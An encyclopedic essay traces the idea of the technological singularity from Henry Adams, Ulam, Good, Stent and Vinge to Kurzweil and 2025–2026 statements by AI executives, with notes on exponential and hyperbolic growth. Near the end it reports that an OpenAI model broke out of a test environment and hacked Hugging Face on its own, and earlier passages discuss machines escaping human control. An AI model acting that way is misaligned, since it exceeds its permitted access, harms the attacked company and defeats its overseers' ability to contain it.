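# The technological singularity: does accelerating technology make the future unpredictable?

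## What does the singularity thesis claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technology changes so fast, or produces minds so far beyond human ones, that nobody living before it can foresee what life will be like afterwards. The singularity thesis is the claim that technological change will become so fast or so novel that present ways of forecasting human affairs will fail. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name in the 1980s and 1990s. The name has since acquired several meanings, which are not always compatible.

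The singularity thesis is usually introduced by comparing how well people in different periods could have predicted life a century later. A well-informed person in 1890 trying to picture 1990 would have had to imagine airliners, antibiotics, television, nuclear weapons and computers, none of which existed. Someone in 1090 could have predicted 1190 fairly well by guessing that life would go on much as before. Defenders of the thesis conclude that the prediction horizon, meaning how far ahead people can foresee the main features of life with useful accuracy, is shrinking, and that it is shorter today than it was in 1890.

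The Independent's *Technology is moving so fast that we can no longer reliably predict*, a column from the late 1990s, illustrates a version of this claim with a single journey. The columnist had travelled from near San Francisco to Atlanta by car, jet, automated tram and underground train in eight hours. A forecaster in 1700, asked how people would make that trip in 1800, would have correctly said "by horse"; it took about three months. A forecaster in 1900 might have imagined a very fast train and missed the aeroplane. But the column also wrongly counts "by horse" as a correct forecast for 1900. Trains had been crossing the continent for thirty years by then, so the forecaster of 1800 would have failed too. The journey is decent evidence that long-range transport forecasts went wrong once industry took off, but poor evidence that they get worse with each century.

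### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable value. For example, 1 divided by x is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, but it has no value when x is zero. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, also has singularities. In some cases, the path of a falling object ends after a finite time and cannot be continued. A typical black hole contains one of these singularities at its centre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many physicists take this as a sign that the theory's description is failing, while others hope for physical phenomena unlike any yet seen.

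Vinge borrowed the term "singularity" for the idea that description fails at such a point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that spread the term, Vinge (1993) called the event a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interviewer described a singularity to him as the point at which a function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge did not mention infinity in his answer, but talked about machines smarter than any human and said he chose the word because things beyond that point are unknowable.

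Popular definitions tend to describe progress as becoming infinite or nearly so. The blog Slate Star Codex, in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), defines the singularity as the point where the rate of technological advance gets near infinity and prediction becomes impossible. Those are two claims, and either could be true without the other. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the word "singularity" leads people to assume a literal mathematical singularity and then dismiss the subject as unphysical, even though few if any writers think progress will become infinite.

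The metaphor also does not require a visible break in history. The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton made this point in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), using language as his example. Human ancestors without speech could not have understood poetry, however long anyone spent explaining it, yet language did not begin at any particular moment. Templeton prefers the image of a blind corner, which a driver cannot see around until reaching it. One reader objected that if machines improved themselves fast enough, people could look back and name the few days in which everything changed. The two views are compatible because a continuous curve can climb so steeply that it looks like a step on the scale of a human life.

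A black hole's event horizon is a much closer image of a limit on foresight than the singularity itself. No light escapes from behind this boundary, so an outside observer cannot see in. The comparison fails in one respect, because an event horizon hides its interior from outsiders permanently, while anyone still alive after a technological singularity could see what had happened. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, adds that the metaphor leaves out how good the change is supposed to be for anyone; an unforeseeable future might be very good or very bad.

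### Three claims under one name

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He attributed to each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

**Accelerating change** is the claim that technology changes faster over time because it helps to make more technology. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The recent past is therefore a poor guide to how much change is coming, though people expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives. The strong version adds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "law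 of accelerating returns" holds that successive technologies add up to lasting exponential growth.

**The event horizon** is Vinge's claim about minds. Human brains have produced all the social and technical progress of the last hundred thousand years. Once technology creates superhuman intelligence, a mind of any kind far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, the future becomes different in kind. The strong version says that it becomes absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what such a mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Anyone who could always predict its moves would have to play as well as it did. Vinge wavered on how strong a claim to make. In an interview with Blaschke, he called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people before it. But in *Singularity: Vinge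 responds*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) said only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which leaves considerable room for forecasting.

**The intelligence explosion**, an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, is a runaway process in which machines design better machines, each step making the next one faster or larger. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence helps produce further technology. The strong version requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process then keeps growing until it meets physical limits, as a nuclear chain reaction does. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself, before the process dies out. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred.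 More recently, the research group Forethought, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, split the feedback into separate loops for AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory, and it might drive an explosion without the other two.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman intelligence to 2099. The forecaster is predicting a world run by superhuman minds, which is impossible according to the event horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that those minds will improve chips no faster than human engineers did, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim.

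Setting a date for the singularity by extending a smooth curve treats the future as predictable, at least up to that date. Vinge could do this without contradiction because he relied on the steady trend in computer hardware to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he didn't know only what would follow. But anyone who holds that the speed of change by itself makes forecasting impossible, and then names the year, is being inconsistent. Decades of regular progress in chips are good evidence for the smooth curves of accelerating change and, if anything, evidence against the idea that fast-moving technology is unpredictable.

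The schools also disagree about what would count as the singularity. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is essential, and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Kurzweil's 2005 definition, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, describes a "future period" in which the pace of change is so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition does not set a sharp boundary for when the period begins or ends.

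Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. Accelerating change, the failure of prediction and the intelligence explosion are on the list, and he regards these as the main groupings, with the emergence of superintelligence as the explosion's result. He also lists:

- technology that speeds up the making of better technology, with or without intelligent machines;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, as when single cells gave rise to animals;
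- a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both the rewards and the instability until a crisis forces a change;
- an inflexion point, where progress is at its fastest and starts to slow;
- literally infinite progress.

Some of these meanings are hard to reconcile. In the inflexion-point meaning, the singularity is when acceleration stops, while in most of the others it is when acceleration gets out of control. The separate claims are clear enough to test, although *The technological singularity definition* (2016) reports that the conflict between accounts has led some to doubt whether the term means anything. Anyone arguing for "the singularity" needs to specify which claim they support.

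### Four things that may be unpredictable

"Unpredictable" can also mean several things. A forecaster may fail to foresee which inventions will come, when they will arrive, what society will do with them, or what a superior mind would choose.

X-rays, discovered in 1895, are the standard example of an invention or discovery that nobody predicted. *Welcome to the Future* quotes Arthur C. Clarke, who said no one had ever imagined them. Galileo could have understood a helicopter or a steam turbine, which extend principles he knew, but a radar station would have baffled him.

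Imagining a development is separate from predicting when it will happen. Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* had put the idea of leaving the planet in print by 1865, yet the later American forecasters whom American Heritage revisited gave no hint that anyone would do it. Conversely, a chip maker can know fairly well how many transistors will fit on a chip in six years and have no idea what customers will do with them.

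*Scientific American* looked back at predictions for the year 2000 that John Elfreth Watkins published in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in 1900. Watkins expected the US population to grow from 76 million to between 350 and 500 million. It was about 304 million when the magazine checked, so even his low estimate was too high, though not far off. He also expected Mexico and Nicaragua to ask to join the United States once the Panama Canal was finished. Unlike population growth, which followed a trend, that outcome depended on what people decided.

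Superior minds raise a different difficulty, because their choices could remain obscure even to someone who knew every future invention and its date. The surprises of the century after 1890 may teach us about predicting inventions, dates and social habits, but they cannot show how hard it is to predict the acts of superhuman minds, because the people who built the world of 1990 were not a more intelligent species than the people of 1890.

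If the singularity is defined by unpredictability, whether it occurs depends on who is predicting and when. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed this problem early. In *Re: Black Goo* (1997), a message to a mailing list, he pointed out that on this definition the singularity would not occur for him if he could make some meaningful prediction about the far future of intelligence, even if growth exploded exactly as Vinge described. The definition can also be too broad. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened, in the industrial revolution and the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses could not forecast over the long term, and human life was transformed. Shalizi calls this a semi-crank notion, but it is still a fair test, because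 anyone who thinks the coming singularity is unprecedented has to name something in it that the nineteenth century lacked. Vinge can name superhuman intelligence, but the test is harder for a writer who relies only on speed and surprise.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-curve growth

Much of the argument about pace comes down to the shape of a curve, and three shapes matter.

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. If it doubles every 10 years, it grows 1,024-fold in a century. It becomes enormous but remains finite at any date.

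In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25, and so on, halving each time. These periods add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into two centuries. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 200 / (200 − t) after t years. At t = 200 the formula divides by zero, which is called a finite-time singularity. The quantity would be infinite at that date, so the formula stops describing the world.

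In logistic growth, which follows an S-curve, a quantity grows nearly exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. How fast it grows depends on both its current size and how far it is below the ceiling. The S-curve below starts by doubling about every 10 years and has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
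| 50 | 32 | 1.33 | 31 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 2 | 506 |
| 150 | 32,768 | 4 | 970 |
| 200 | 1,048,576 | infinite | 999 |

The hyperbolic quantity is by far the smallest for nearly the whole two centuries. With a year to go, it has reached 200 while the exponential one is close to a million. The hyperbolic quantity takes the lead with less than two hours left. A process that has grown slowly so far may therefore still be hyperbolic. But a good hyperbolic fit doesn't mean that anything infinite will happen, since some limit must break the pattern first. Sandberg quotes the view that such infinities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, the formula must fail by the date it predicts, and that date may also mark a real change in the world.

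No year on an exponential curve stands out as the date of a singularity. A quantity that doubles every decade does so whether it starts from 1 or from a million. Forecasters who derive a date from an exponential trend must first choose a threshold, such as computing power equal to that of a human brain, and justify that choice separately.

The S-curve is hard to forecast because at year 50 it is only about 3 per cent below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Its absolute growth is fastest around year 100, when it is halfway to the ceiling. This point would be the singularity under the inflexion-point definition. An exponential fitted to the figures for the first 50 years and extended to year 150 would give about 30,000, while the true value would be 970.

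## Where did the idea come from?

The claim that progress is speeding up towards a point where we can no longer foresee the future is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams quantified it in the 1900s. Over the next century, other writers replaced nearly every part of his argument: the quantity that grows, the reason foresight fails, and the predicted date.

### Henry Adams measures progress in coal

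In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, Adams used coal to measure progress. The useful power obtained from the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines in 1900 got three or four times as much work out of each ton as those of 1840. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes.

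Adams had no statistics for the years before 1820. He suggested a doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and carried a similar rate back to 1400. If the doubling time fell from 25 or 50 years to ten, growth was faster than exponential, but the earlier part of the curve is guesswork. The later part has a constant doubling time, so it is ordinary exponential growth, in which no date stands out. Adams also offered a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's, and conceded that any other formula would do as well.

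Adams concluded that acceleration made the future harder to foresee, anticipating the modern comparison between 1890 and 1990. By his reckoning, ten doublings since 1800 had multiplied the forces at society's disposal about a thousandfold. He wrote that the Americans of 1800 had been foolish to try to educate the Americans of 1900, and that his own generation would be blinder still about the Americans of 2000. He nevertheless predicted that they would control unlimited power, think in complexities that earlier minds could not imagine, and find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. One more generation of acceleration, he thought, would require "a new social mind". Adams accepted that growth might end, since if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it "must reach its limits of growth". But he pointed out that the acceleration had continued even though scientists fifty years earlier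 had assumed it could not last.

### A date from square roots

Adams arrived at a date five years later, in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He finished the essay on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Henry's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title refers to the physicist Willard Gibbs's phase rule, which deals with the conditions under which a substance is a solid, a liquid or a vapour. Adams treated human thought as a substance that stays in one phase for a long time and then passes abruptly into another.

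Adams distinguished a Religious Phase, which lasted from remote prehistory until about 1600, and a Mechanical Phase, which began with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes and ended in 1900. An Electric Phase came next, and an Ethereal Phase would follow, named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists then thought carried light. To calculate how long each phase would last, he borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity. He assumed that the average motion of thought in each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before, and that each phase therefore lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years.

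The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, so by Adams's square-root rule the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years, which he found tolerable. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, or about 17 (he wrote seventeen and a half), and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last the square root of that, about four years, and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

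As an alternative, Adams wrote that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the Ethereal Phase would run until about 2025. He didn't print the calculation, but his method gives nearly the same date. A phase from 1600 to 2000 lasts 400 years, the square root of 400 is 20, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5. Adding 20 and 4.5 years to 2000 gives the middle of 2024. He also accepted that a physicist might end the Mechanical Phase around 1870, when the dynamo appeared, or might want to wait another fifty years. The same method gives an end date for each choice.

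| Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1600–1900 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1600–1950 | 18.7 years | 4.3 years | 1973 |
| 1600–2000 | 20.0 years | 4.5 years | 2024 |

The limit always falls 20 to 25 years after the Mechanical Phase ends, so its date depends almost entirely on when Adams chose to end that phase. He got 2025 by adding a century to the figure he preferred, though the year may look prescient to readers who have lived through the recent AI boom.

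A worse fault is that the method's results change with the unit of time. The Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years. The Ethereal Phase would then last less than eight months and end in 1905, more than three years before Adams finished the essay. In centuries, the same rule puts the end after 2200. The formula also never reaches infinity, and Adams's sequence ends in 1921 only because he named no more phases. Repeated square roots of a number greater than one approach one but never pass it, so later phases, measured in years, would each last a little over a year, without end.

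He was unsure what would follow. Thought might settle into the long stationary state that the economist John Stuart Mill had expected, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as water turning into vapour.

It is uncertain how seriously Adams meant any of this. He introduced the exercise as a guess made "merely for the amusement of guessing", while his brother Brooks wrote in the same volume that Henry loved paradox but was intensely serious about his philosophy. Historians have disagreed mainly over a companion piece of 1910, in which Adams argued from the second law of thermodynamics that civilisation was running down. Burich recounts in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* that William Jordy, in his standard study of 1952, attributed the argument to distortion and ignorance of science, and that most biographers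 agreed that Adams meant it literally. A few thought he was deliberately pushing scientific determinism to an absurd extreme. Burich also raises the possibility that Adams had chosen a riddle to confound his colleagues.

The law of acceleration has lasted better than the phases. A recent Hudson Institute commentary still calls American progress the "Adams curve", and argues that the COVID pandemic and the rise of AI have largely refuted the claim that it was flattening.

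### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for his friend, who had founded game theory and shaped the design of early computers. Ulam recalled one of their conversations, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These changes seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue as people knew it.

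This is Ulam's summary of a conversation, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own statement. Ulam did not say which of them used the word "singularity". The conversation was about ordinary technological progress and human interests, and Ulam mentioned no thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on the theory of automata. In the sentence before, von Neumann worries that civilisation may stop valuing science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind".

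Ulam and von Neumann both knew the mathematical meaning of "essential singularity". Near one, a function takes almost every possible value instead of climbing steadily towards infinity. If they meant it that way, they were describing wild unpredictability more than infinite speed, but one adjective in an obituary is too little evidence to settle it. Ulam also reported that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were correct, but that he was wrong to expect another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

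### Good's machine that designs machines

Adams and von Neumann described progress as accelerating, and I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. Turing had already suggested part of the idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. The timeline dates Good's idea of a runaway process to 1959.

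In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how the runaway might start. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

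Good anticipated several difficulties. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he would let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. Rival machines might come into conflict, so he thought there should eventually be just one, controlled by the United Nations. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. If there were a ceiling, computers would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but their work would mostly lack inspiration by the standards of gifted humans. The editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them.

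I. J. Good published the famous version in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He began by stating that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, which he defined as one that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

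Good's definition implies that the machine could design better machines, because it includes skill at design. But it doesn't establish how much better each generation would be or how long it would take to build, and an "explosion" depends on both. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention we need to make only on the condition that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The quotation site organism.earth ends the sentence before that condition, which makes Good appear more carefree than he was.

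Good's argument concerns the cause and speed of progress. He did not argue that the future would be unknowable, and he forecast in some detail the politics, unemployment and medical advances of a world with ultraintelligent machines.

### Stent expects progress to end

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent agreed that progress was accelerating but drew the opposite conclusion in his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*. According to side-by-side reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, two scientists at the California Institute of Technology, Stent held that progress had been accelerating for many millennia, but that people had formed the concept of progress only about two centuries ago, when change became fast enough to notice within a lifetime. He thought that anything accelerating in this way must reach an upper limit, and that the limit was near.

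Stent's main reason was psychological. He argued that economic insecurity gives people a strong drive to master the world around them, and that this drive creates progress. Progress then creates security, and secure parents raise children without the drive, so progress undermines its own cause. Stent saw the beats and hippies near his laboratory in Berkeley as the first citizens of a contented and idle world, which he compared to Polynesia.

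He also expected science to run out of worthwhile problems. He thought chemistry and biology would soon have no deep questions left. Physics had no natural end, but it was becoming too expensive and its aims were growing unclear. Mathematics was also endless, but the human brain might not have evolved to handle the mathematics to come.

Delbruck found the case for a limit persuasive and called the book bold and important. Dickerson objected that Stent was inconsistent, since he considered some sciences finished because their subject was finite and physics finished because its subject was infinite. As a counterexample to Stent, he pointed to farming, which freed people from the daily struggle for food around 9000 BC. Some may have chosen idleness, but the surplus supported full-time craftsmen and eventually cities. A hunter of that age would have predicted decline because he could not imagine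 what people would do with the time. The example counts against Stent's view of how people behave once their needs are met, but it does not show that progress has no limit. Dickerson also noted that farm technology changed relatively little between the first burst of domestication and modern times, so one acceleration had already ended in a plateau.

Vinge built on an exception that Stent made to his own projections. According to Vinge, Stent wrote that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break them. Such minds would not necessarily lose their drive through a comfortable upbringing, and they would not have the limits of the human brain.

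### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge remembered first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that if people ever created an intelligence equal to their own, the creative impetus would soon no longer come from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. His argument combined Good's proposed cause, machine intelligence, with Adams's worry that people would be unable to foresee the future. Vinge later read Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and saw that von Neumann had had a similar idea, but thought it "not quite the same thing" because it didn't involve creating something smarter than people.

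Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a column of some 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also wrote that it had become impossible for novelists to write a realistic story about an interstellar future. Anyone who set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

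Vinge left the singularity itself out of his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). According to the SF Encyclopedia, his characters pass the crucial period in suspended time and emerge after the rest of humanity has vanished, apparently into a singularity.

Vinge gave the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had teased him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes:

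- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, the trend on which he based his date. Most later discussion has focused on the first route, but Vinge thought the third might well be easier. He reasoned that improving a human mind should be simpler than designing a new one from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He called this "intelligence amplification" and suggested projects for it, including chess tournaments open to human-computer teams. He thought the internet was progressing faster than any other project on the list and might bring on the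 singularity first.

Vinge's central analogy for the singularity is the rise of humankind. Animals can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such simulations far faster would be as radical a departure from the human past as humans were from other animals. Developments that people expected in a million years, if ever, might arrive within a century.

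The analogy with animals is better evidence that change will speed up than that the future will be unpredictable. It gives one past case where a new kind of mind greatly sped up change. But no animal ever tried to forecast human history, so the case can't show how well a species that can forecast would do. Vinge recognized that speed alone might not make a mind incomprehensible. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might go through a thousand years of "doggy living" without gaining any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

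By 1993 Vinge was treating the novelist's problem as evidence. He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wonders millions of years ahead, but now even empires within the solar system seemed to belong to the time after the wall. This shows what a small group of writers, many of whom read one another, found plausible, but it is weak evidence about the future itself. Vinge saw it as an early symptom that should spread. He also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace sooner. Ideas that took decades to sink in when he began writing now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

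He also described what people would see if no singularity was coming, more clearly than most of its advocates have. Estimates of the brain's computing power varied enormously at the time. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than others assumed, in which case the computers of the time might be ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were sound, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Very powerful machines would exist, but nothing would ever "wake up". The period would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress, very much as Stent had predicted.

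Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought that attempts to confine such machines would fail and that competition would undermine any ban on building them. He considered human extinction one possible outcome. Even in the best case, in which people themselves became the superhuman minds, he expected that selves could merge, be copied, and grow or shrink. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil.

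### From mailing lists to an institute

The Extropians were the first organised group to take up the idea. They were a Californian movement of technological optimists that grew up around the magazine *Extropy* from 1988. They hoped to overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of human intelligence. In the 1990s, their mailing list and others like it brought together people who would later shape the debate, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

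Writers soon began to use the term more loosely than Vinge had. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story in which a character credits the singularity to "Vernor and Vinge" and defines it as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, with no mention of superhuman minds. In 1994 a writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* mocked enthusiasts as victims of an illness who talked excitedly about the singularity and thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. Damien Broderick's *The Spike* (1997), one of the first books on the subject for general readers, put the upheaval around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030.

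Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based it on his law of accelerating returns, making measured curves central again, as they had been for Adams. He expected human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by about 2045. Vinge thought people could not see past the singularity, but Kurzweil described life after it at length, including its medicine, its virtual worlds and its effects on the human body.

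Yudkowsky took up Good's side of the argument. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to hasten superhuman AI but within a few years aimed to make it safe. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), a book chapter by two of the institute's leaders, treats "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The chapter lists their employer under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute had just changed its name after selling the old one to Singularity University, a business-education venture that Kurzweil had co-founded.

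The word "singularity" lost standing in the 2010s, even as the idea behind it kept its own. In 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* described Kurzweil's tone when he spoke of the singularity as "both ominous and worshipful". Bostrom mostly avoided the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to make the subject respectable, because he found it confusing and too closely tied to techno-utopian hopes. Researchers talked instead about superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) and AI safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss the singularity over lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*.

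### The laboratories take up the word

Altman (2025) brought the term back in June 2025 with *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he announced that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". As evidence he pointed to AI tools that help researchers build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that it was different from a system rewriting its own code without human help. He also described two slower feedback loops: AI earns money that pays for more computing infrastructure, and robots may eventually build more robots and data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that people hotly debated the claim on social media, and that new research suggested he might be right.

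Altman used Vinge's vocabulary to describe a very different future. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but that it is one smooth curve and will probably feel manageable to live through. This describes an exponential accurately, but such a curve has no distinct point that could be a horizon anyone had just crossed. Altman also forecast systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He found only the discoveries of 2035 hard to imagine, whereas Vinge had chosen the name "singularity" because he thought the future would be unpredictable.

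Other industry leaders followed in 2026, in the order Shivam sets out in *AI singularity explained*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk posted on 22 July that "we are in the Singularity", and Altman said much the same on a podcast three days later. ABC News noted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. The model had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

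The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus soon objected that none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he rejected each of the available meanings because people could still switch the systems off, had not merged with machines, and could still see some way into the future. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said in March that artificial general intelligence had effectively arrived, yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

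Bostrom was less dismissive. The Week quotes him as seeing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, in systems that still could not learn continually and so resembled a brilliant recruit always on the first day of the job. He added that people might never know when they had passed the threshold, just as someone falling into a large black hole notices nothing special at the event horizon. If that is right, ordinary daily life is not evidence for or against Altman's claim, and the argument has to depend on measurements of what AI systems contribute to research.

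Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, relied on this kind of evidence in "Inside the Event Horizon", a lecture he gave in October 2026 at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) wrote that AI had begun to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously, and that the world was evidently in the early stages of the singularity. He acknowledged that he was both describing these events and helping to cause them. He told the economists, bankers and policymakers in the audience to expect rapid change, and spent most of the lecture on how humanity could share the benefits if it exercised "proper foresight and restraint".

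## How much of 1990 did people foresee in 1890?

Many people in the 1890s wrote down what they expected of the future, and some wrote about the 1990s specifically. Their predictions are evidence of what a well-informed person of the time could have pictured. Several writers described television, and a few expected people to cross oceans by air. But the best-known forecasts of the period contain nothing like antibiotics, nuclear weapons or computers.

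### The forecasters

The largest set of forecasts came from the American Press Association, which supplied ready-made articles to weekly newspapers. Before the Chicago world's fair of 1893, it asked 74 prominent Americans what life would be like in a hundred years. They included the industrialist George Westinghouse and the politician William Jennings Bryan, according to World's Fair Chicago 1893's *Fair of the Future* (2024). The historian Dave Walter later collected their essays in *Today Then* (1992). American Heritage's review of the book says that most contributors picked one or two topics from a long list and seem to have dashed off their answers. Terence Powderly, who had led the Knights of Labor, then the best-known American trade union body, recalled a limit of 600 words in *Prediction of What the World Would Look Like in 100 Years*.

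Seven years later, the *Ladies' Home Journal* published the list. In *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, Watkins (1900) said he had asked the "wisest and most careful men" in science and learning what would happen in their own fields before 2001. He did not name them, so nobody can tell how much of the list was his own.

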